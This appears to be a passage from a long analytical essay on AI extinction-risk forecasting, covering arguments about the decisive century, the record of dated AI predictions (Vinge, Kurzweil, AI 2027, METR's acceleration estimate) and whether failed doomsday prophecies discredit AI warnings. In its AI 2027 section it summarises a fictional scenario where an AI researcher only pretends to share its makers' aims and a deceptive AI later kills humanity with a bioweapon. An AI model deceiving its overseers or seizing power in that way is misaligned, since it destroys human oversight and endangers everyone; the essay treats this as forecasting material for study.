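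On Ord's figures, the second effect is the important one. His estimates imply a risk this century of about 10% from AI and 1 in 15 from other dangers. If the other dangers stay at 1 in 15 every century, permanently removing the AI risk is worth only about 1.5 centuries in Thorstad's model. If a superintelligence also brought later risk down to 1 in 10,000, Ord's estimate for all natural risks together, removing the AI risk would be worth about 1,000 centuries.

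AI can therefore provide the reason that Thorstad asks for, but only if it is aligned, can stop anyone on Earth from building a catastrophic weapon, and keeps that ability for thousands of years. An AI or a group of people with that much control could also set humanity's values permanently, so this kind of safety would bring the lock-in that Karnofsky describes. The argument doesn't apply if AI spreads gradually and leaves power divided among many countries and companies. AI might then make it easier to design a lethal virus and keep the risk high.

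If a safe superintelligence would end other dangers, delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. McAleese guesses that each extra year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, while natural dangers add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year. Ord's estimate for all dangers other than AI is about 0.07 points a year. On these numbers, waiting is much safer. McAleese calls his alignment figure very uncertain, but it would have to be about fifteen times too high for hurrying to be safer.

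### From a decisive century to a decisive year

None of these arguments implies a particular year. If the decisive event were certain to happen this century and equally likely in each of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, each year would have a chance of about 1.4%. Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts are not much more concentrated. He put the chance for the period from 2036 to 2060 at less than 40%, which averages at most about 1.7% a year.

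The length of the decisive period depends on how fast things change. In his note on the meaning of the phrase, Karnofsky imagines the first bacteria announcing the most important five billion years and someone in the Scientific Revolution announcing the most important millennium. Digital people in 2080, who think much faster than humans, might speak of the most important decade, and their more advanced successors of the most important day. He adds that "they could all be right". If superintelligence improves itself over days or weeks, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky have suggested, the century could contain a decisive week, though people would have to know which week it was to plan around it.

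People may be able to do most about the event before the year it happens. MacAskill defines influence as depending on knowledge as well as timing, and he notes that occasions before a lock-in can be very influential. In 1970, people could do little about misaligned AI because nobody knew what kind of system it would be. In the final month before a takeover, researchers might understand the system very well but have no time to use that knowledge. The best time to act would fall somewhere between, possibly years before anything visible happened.

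A claim about a particular year therefore needs its own evidence, though less than MacAskill's prior might suggest. If the decisive year is equally likely to fall anywhere in 10,000 centuries, or a million years, the evidence would have to favour a given year by about a million to one to bring it to even odds. A reader who already accepts that the decisive year lies between 2027 and 2100 needs only 73 to 1. Measurements of AI progress could conceivably provide evidence that strong, but the limits on economic growth can't, because they leave room for more than 8,000 years of further growth.

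## What became of dated AI predictions

Nearly all dated predictions about AI concern what machines will be able to do, such as pass for a person in conversation, do any office job or take over AI research. Hardly any give a year for human extinction, so only the predictions about ability have a record long enough to study.

### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, so he also gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but 2030 is still four years away. He mentioned human extinction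 as one possible result and gave no date for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts were less accurate. In 1999, aged about twenty, he argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would destroy humanity by default. Two years later the institute he had co-founded, now MIRI, guessed that an AI it built would surpass the human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Neither forecast came true. The nanotechnology forecast is the closest any leading figure who warns about AI has come to giving a failed date for extinction, although it concerned a different technology and he thought that building superintelligence first could prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of someone else with the same name. These failed forecasts may be part of the reason he now refuses to name a year.

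Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has kept that date since. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. Whether he is on course depends on the test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people chatting for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. But the bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass.

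Two other forecasters, like Kurzweil, based their predictions on how much computing the human brain seems to do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists their dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In November 2026 he still put the chance at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

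The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good track record, meaning that the old dates seem to hold up well compared with what the forecasters' contemporaries would probably have said. That does not make them correct. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not arrived yet, and Moravec's first has passed and was wrong.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examined a larger sample, a database of 257 statements about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones still open. The paper also tested the old joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it.

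A prediction set 15 to 25 years ahead is suspicious because that distance suits the forecaster. It is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong soon. If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all predicted the same number of years, their forecasts were probably not based on any measurement.

Armstrong and Sotala's other well-known result, that experts predicted no differently from amateurs, came from a spreadsheet error. The research group AI Impacts reanalysed the data and noticed that the database had no column separating experts from other people. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column recording how each person arrived at the prediction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters itself, the groups did differ, and researchers working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, though this does not show that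 either group was accurate.

AI Impacts also noted that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in a century. By comparing published predictions with surveys, it estimated that this bias shifts the median by less than a decade. The reanalysis still found predictions clustered at 15 to 25 years, since that result never depended on the misread column. But the newest predictions in the sample date from about 2012, and 15 to 25 years after that is 2027 to 2037, so the study could show only that the early forecasts had failed.

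### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-documented recent forecast, is a story that describes month by month how AI might develop from clumsy assistants into superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted it to be concrete enough for readers to judge years later who had been right.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. A year later a system called Agent-2 triples the pace. Its successors automate most of the research during 2027. One of them, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher that only pretends to share its makers' aims.

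The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the American government takes firmer control, brings in outside overseers and slows down, and humans stay in charge. In the other, described in a summary on the AI 2027 website, the United States follows a deceptive AI's advice and builds robots as fast as it can. In 2030, once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. The year in the title refers to the AI's abilities and is three years before the extinction in this ending.

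The forecasters' date of 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year for superintelligence, rather than their median, the year by which they thought it as likely as not. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its mode, because the tail holds a lot of probability spread thinly over many years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the earlier year because it was still his mode, and "because it would be annoying to change". The others had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

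The smaller details were less likely still. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, then filled in specifics they knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story acquire. *AI 2027* also includes the caveat that progress during the decisive year could be up to about five times slower or faster. These caveats were in print from the start, but more people saw the title, and the team added a clarification to the foreword in November 2025.

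### The dates move later, then earlier

Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to 2030 in November. In December the team published a new model whose median for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old one. Lifland and his colleagues attributed about two of the five years to giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had effectively ignored that new ideas become harder to find, and it also contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Revised parameters added the last year, though only about 0.6 of that year came from measured progress being slower than they had assumed. The dates moved later mainly because the forecasters had found mistakes in their reasoning.

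Newspapers reported this as a bigger retreat than it was. The *Guardian*'s headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", also presented a forecast of AI ability as a forecast of destruction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several articles made the shift look larger by comparing the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The correction is fair, but those are still delays of about two and a half and three and a half years within nine months.

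Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then checked the scenario's first year against events. For each number they worked out how fast reality was moving compared with the story, and on aggregate the answer was about 65%. A milestone that the scenario places 20 months after publication would at that pace take

20 / 0.65 ≈ 31 months

The scenario's predictions were furthest off in software. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programming faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for the leading company, but its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations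 but struggle to find regular users.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and their median was 84%. A critic at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, thought even 65% was too generous, because it rested largely on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The amount by which AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is relevant to whether AI is useful, but it does not answer the criticism about research.

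By July 2026 newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August the team put it at 70–90%, though it also admitted clear misses. In the scenario, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026, which had not happened. OpenBrain also has security good enough to stop major criminal groups, which the team thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had achieved.

The forecasts had already begun to shorten in April. The team relied heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how quickly the horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes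 about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate, so the forecast shortened partly because of measurement and partly because of his revised impression of how good a system must be.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, doubling every five months, with 20 needed for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

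5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The result is sensitive to the starting point, on which the evidence conflicts. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself suspected was too low, and starting from 1.2 pushes the date back to about May 2029.

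Three different methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed what they already thought. The August forecasts also assume that nobody slows down, whereas the team had not previously been clear whether it was making that assumption or forecasting what would actually happen. Because a slowdown can only delay the milestones, forecasts that assume none give earlier dates and are not strictly comparable with the older ones.

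### The METR estimate and the November update

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team's main public measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

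This figure is less certain than "twice as fast" suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but outsiders cannot examine them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

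AI progress can also accelerate without AI speeding up its own development. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People invented that technique, and its gains may not repeat. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, since other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

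Lifland and colleagues turned these two estimates into dates in their November update. They first calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic move 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's numbers if 80% of the doubling is taken on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The 1.7 figure put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Research speed-up had been the scenario's least accurate prediction earlier in the year, and was now the measure on which reality was ahead of it. Either AI's contribution grew enormously in a few months, or at least one of the estimates was poor.

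They then used several methods to estimate when there would be a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
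| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

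The agreement in the table is weaker support than five separate methods would provide, because most of the methods draw on the same company's data and two can use its employees' reports about themselves. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, so the February date in the last row comes from the small share of simulations that happened to run fast enough. If the model is wrong about why progress accelerated, those simulations matched the evidence by luck and are a poor guide to what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

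Perhaps the model was sound and METR's estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, and the same calculation then gives 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so the bottom of METR's range is consistent with one well-informed forecast.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, checked whether METR's central estimate was plausible by calculating how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working to match it. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace of progress through software alone requires improving algorithms two to three times as fast. Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast,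 which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Sustaining that pace for months takes more, perhaps ten times, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This lends some support to METR's estimate, but Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and programmers have previously overestimated how much AI helps them. In a METR trial published in July 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

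### Forecasters who expect later dates

Other forecasters give dates decades later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming this happens this century.

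The panel's date differs from 2027 partly because the panel answered a different question. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to excel at one occupation, while the panel's AI has to excel at all of them, so the panel's date depends on the last occupation that AI masters. AI could take years longer to master law, therapy or school administration than AI research. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down AI development, an assumption the panel did not make. In addition, the panel answered six months before METR's report.

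Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is close to the panel's and, if anything, more demanding, since it requires AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecasters put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35–65%. The panel's median would also be later if the question allowed for the milestone not arriving this century. The remaining gap of about twenty years is a real disagreement, most likely over whether AI that can do AI research would quickly master everything else.

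Small changes of wording can move a single group's answers by even more. In 2023, researchers led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. They gave an aggregate median of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. Respondents placed it 69 years later, which means that many of them had no settled forecast. The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year that matched a given probability, as the AI Futures Project notes.

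Forecasters with short timelines have a mixed record in the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts collected before 2025 with that year's results. The group as a whole overestimated benchmark scores, and people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to guess higher. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 81%. But the same forecasters expected only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

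### Whether the date always recedes

If a predicted date moves back by a year every year, the event stays the same distance away, as nuclear fusion is said to be always thirty years off. Comparing the number of years between each forecast and its predicted date shows whether this is happening. The following medians for AGI come from the AI Futures Project's own history and its April 2026 update. Distances are rounded to the nearest half year, and a forecast that names only a year is treated as the middle of that year.

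| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Lifland's median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | – | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30.5 | – | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 | 39 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | 2050 | 28 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 | 2038 | 14.5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.5 | 2035 | 9.5 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 3 | Mid-2033 | 7 |

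For most of this period, the time remaining until the predicted dates shrank by much more than the time that had passed. It grew during 2025, and anyone who made the charge that November had good grounds, because both men thought AGI was further away than they had when the scenario appeared seven months earlier. In 2026 the remaining time shrank again. The first two entries are rough because the project inferred them from the probability Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040.

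The forecasters gave reasons for each change. Lifland shortened his timeline in 2022 after AI did far better than he had expected on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. Kokotajlo lengthened his in February 2025, when he accepted an argument about the gap between success on benchmarks and useful work. Lifland did the same that July, after corrections to the team's model and the METR trial in which developers had slowed down. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would shorten his timeline if benchmark trends continued or sped up, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled. The benchmark trends held up, and he shortened his timeline. These forecasters have mostly revised their dates in advance, unlike Miller's followers, who recalculated after their date had passed.

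That December, though, Kokotajlo also wrote that he had private information, planned to update his forecast within a few months, and expected to move it towards shorter timelines. This is odd, because someone who expects to move a forecast in a particular direction should usually move it at once. He turned out to be right about the direction, which suggests that his published median was later than he actually believed.

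Most other forecasts revised since 2020 have also moved earlier. Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040. A model by the AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, and with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Surveys of AI researchers gave 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Moravec moved his date later by thirty years, Yudkowsky stopped naming one, and Kurzweil and Legg have not changed theirs.

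The charge fits the history of the field better than it fits these individuals. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and others were still predicting similar gaps long after 1985. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel continues the pattern, since its dates of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years from 2026, inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. The short timelines that attract the charge do not fit this pattern. That does not make 2027 more accurate than 2050, because a forecaster can get steadily closer to a date that turns out to be wrong.

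Several of these dates are near. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly false by the middle of 2027, although it leaves open how likely Anthropic meant the outcome to be. The AI Futures Project predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence by 2030.

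## Whether failed doomsday predictions discredit AI warnings

Wikipedia lists more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, and every one whose date has passed was wrong. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares AI warnings with these predictions and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

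Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, a post on a forum for people trying to do as much good as they can with their time and money, gives a more careful version of the argument that failed predictions discredit AI warnings. He imagines a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20, and that people will get heaven if they have prepared and death or hell if they haven't. Briggs thinks most arguments for large investments in alignment have this form. All such claims have been wrong so far, so he gives new ones a weight very close to zero. A survey of experts who believe the claim would not change his view much, because deferring to the experts behind earlier claims would have misled people.

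Judging AI warnings by the record of failed doomsday predictions is reasonable for someone who can't judge the technical case. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to the hinge of history, gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of coming true after 200 failures, or about 0.5%. But a 0.5% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected 40 million deaths, so it doesn't follow that governments can ignore the warning. In practice, few people would give a new prediction like Harold Camping's even a 0.5% chance, because they would judge it more by how he got his date than by the number of earlier failures.

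### The choice of comparison class

The 200 failed predictions are relevant only if AI warnings are the same kind of prediction. Thelot thinks they are because both follow a plot in six stages: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a perfect new age. But true warnings can follow this plot too. His example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and the asteroid in that story is real. His AI version also combines different people's views. The prophecy and the new age come from those who promise that technology will free humans from their bodies, while the threat comes from those who fear it.

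In an essay on the credibility of apocalyptic claims, a student of philosophy and religious studies argues that anyone who predicts the end should show how the prediction differs from the failed ones and why the difference makes it more credible. The student thinks climate scientists meet this standard. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 matched the observed rate. The student thinks AI researchers fall short because they lack comparable data and have a history of broken promises. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, for example, cost the government $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992.

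The test is fair, but the student's verdict is partly out of date. METR and others now measure AI progress, and some recent forecasts, such as those for the Mathematical Olympiad, underestimated that progress. The comparison also favours climate science less than it seems to, because the 17 models predicted temperatures, not the collapse of civilisation. Forecasters in both fields have a track record on measurable trends, but not on whether those trends end in catastrophe.

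Some readers of Briggs's post suggested other comparisons. A physicist in 1942 could have warned that atomic weapons were coming without knowing whether they would take ten years or a hundred. A scout in 1519 could have told the Aztec emperor that strangers had landed on the coast, and an emperor tired of his priests' false alarms might have ignored him. Briggs replied that he meant a narrower class of claims, in which a godlike being brings either heaven or ruin. He later praised another suggestion, that AI may be a real danger that people describe as a messiah story because they have no better way to explain something so strange. If so, readers should distrust details that fit the story too neatly, such as a single all-powerful machine, but the danger could still be real.

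Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, makes the argument using secular predictions. Shortly after the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close and inescapable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. These predictions are harder for people who warn about AI to dismiss than religious prophecies, since Morgenthau was an expert writing about weapons that existed. But Mueller also approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint helped to prevent nuclear war, the danger was real and warnings may have encouraged the restraint, although Morgenthau was still wrong that nothing could be done.

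The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) claims in its subheading that dire predictions "have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance". Most of those predictions were about much smaller harms. Victorian doctors feared that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman in public in 1889. A writer on AI safety who looked for predictions that trains or electricity would end the world found none. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Warnings from leading researchers that their own field's technology could end humanity are much rarer. Nuclear weapons are the clearest earlier example, and there are too few such cases to give a useful base rate.

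Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, attacked a weaker version of the argument in 2024. He called it the "coffeepocalypse", after a social media thread which implied that fears about AI were as empty as past fears about coffee. Alexander argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. The example may be meant to remind readers that panics usually come to nothing, but that would require showing that panics are more common than dangers people wrongly ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and he doubts that anyone has. He acknowledged that he had liked a similar argument on the other side, Stuart Russell's point that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander added that even the fears about coffee were not silly, because kings worried that coffee houses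 would breed revolution, and they did.

Thelot avoids part of this objection by citing 200 cases instead of one. But his list covers only predictions that the whole world would end, so it leaves out the wars, plagues and invasions that people foresaw and survived to write about. Warnings of ordinary hazards come true much more often. About one in four tornado warnings in the United States in 2003 was followed by a tornado, according to *False alarms and close calls*.

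| Comparison class | Record | Main difference from AI extinction warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and other dates for the end of the world | More than 200, none right | Most dates came from scripture or revelation |
| American tornado warnings, 2003 | About 24% right | Forecasters can check each one within hours |
| Secular warnings of world war or famine | Wars and famines happened, but not the predicted collapse | People had seen earlier wars and famines |
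| Forecasts of human-level AI | Early ones failed; some recent ones were too cautious | They predict ability, not extinction |

AI warnings resemble the last row of the table in their evidence and the first row in the size of the event they predict. Because no row is an obvious match, a careful reader would start from a range of base rates rather than from zero.

### What survivors can learn from survival

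Nobody will survive to add a correct prediction of human extinction to Wikipedia's list of doomsday predictions. Even on the day before a real extinction, the list would contain only failures. Its perfect record of failure therefore seems worthless as evidence.

Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar point about natural disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). However common fatal disasters are, observers will always find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) proposed a measure of how much survivors underestimate the risk as a result. Bostrom and two colleagues later used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe.

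For example, suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Most histories with many eruptions end in extinction. Survivors will therefore typically find eruptions in only about one in eleven past periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out an important piece of evidence, namely that the survivors are alive. On the volcano's numbers, the chance of surviving ten periods is about 0.25% if eruptions have a 50% chance per period, but about 43% if they have a 1 in 11 chance:

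(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025

(10/11 + 1/11 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. Thomas shows that this cancels the distortion, so the frequency that survivors find is a good guide. He imagines a Martian studying the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike an Earthling, she could have found that everyone on Earth was dead. But since both know the same facts about the eruptions, they should give the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with a catastrophe that kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky have also been lucky, but that gives them no reason to distrust their geological record.

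If Thomas is right, people who worry about AI can't dismiss the failed predictions by arguing that nobody would be left to record a correct one. If each of the 200 predictions had a 5% chance of being right, humanity would have had about a 1 in 28,500 chance of surviving them all. At 1% each, the chance would have been about 13%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 5% chance per prediction, but weak evidence against a 1% chance. Even so, the calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the predictions as independent, when many of the prophets relied on the same few chapters of the Bible.

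People can learn from survival only about dangers they have already faced. Nobody in 1900 could have estimated the risk of nuclear war from 2,000 centuries of human history, and people have not yet lived alongside a superintelligence. The failure of Miller's prediction for 1843 is evidence about his method, and it bears on AI only if the people warning about AI use a similar one.

Even when people have survived a danger every time they faced it, other evidence can outweigh that record. A reply in the discussion of *Anthropically Blind* describes a game in which a player tosses several coins and dies if all of them come up 1. Some coins can never come up 1. A player with two coins who has seen each come up 1, in different rounds, knows that both can. If each does so half the time, she has a one-in-four chance of dying on the next toss, even though she has survived every round so far. Similarly,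 separate evidence that AI can escape control and that it can do enormous harm could justify concern before the two happen together.

The survivor effect doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife predicted mass starvation by the end of the 1970s. Plenty of people would have survived to confirm the prediction if it had come true, so its failure counts fully against forecasts that rely on the same reasoning.

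### How much the source matters

Ehrlich later said that the collapse of civilisation was a "near certainty" within decades. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) argues that his failed famine forecast is a reason for scepticism, since he may still be relying on the same false premises, but that it doesn't show he is wrong now. The famine forecast failed largely because farming became much more productive, so a reader should check whether the new forecast also leaves out improvements of that kind.

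The same test applies to Yudkowsky, who as a young man expected nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction by default. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, understands this view to have been a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. Yudkowsky now argues similarly that a new technology kills everyone by default. The failed prediction is a reason to doubt his confidence in that kind of reasoning, but it has no bearing on METR's measurements. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

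A forecaster's record has to include false alarms as well as successes. *Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts*, a study of economic forecasters, recommends discounting a good record of predicting turning points if the forecaster achieved it by ignoring the risk of false warnings. An economist who predicts a recession every year will never miss one, and someone who always expects AI to leap ahead likewise deserves little credit for the years when it does.

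Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suggests that companies exaggerate criticism of their own technology to advertise its power, which he calls "criti-hype". If a company would issue a warning whether or not it was true, that is a good reason to discount the warning. But even if a motive to exaggerate made the warning worthless as evidence, that would not be evidence that AI is safe.

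Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's warning that humanity might not survive the next five years. But he accepts that Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can probably report what people there think. Other things Coxon says are speculative or outside his expertise. A reader can believe Coxon about what people at the companies think and still treat his forecast of extinction as one opinion among many.

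### Updating a low base rate

Even a reader who starts from the 200 failures should be willing to change their mind. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recommends judging precursors, the early signs of an accident, by how often they appear without danger (false positives) and how often they fail to appear when there is danger (false negatives).

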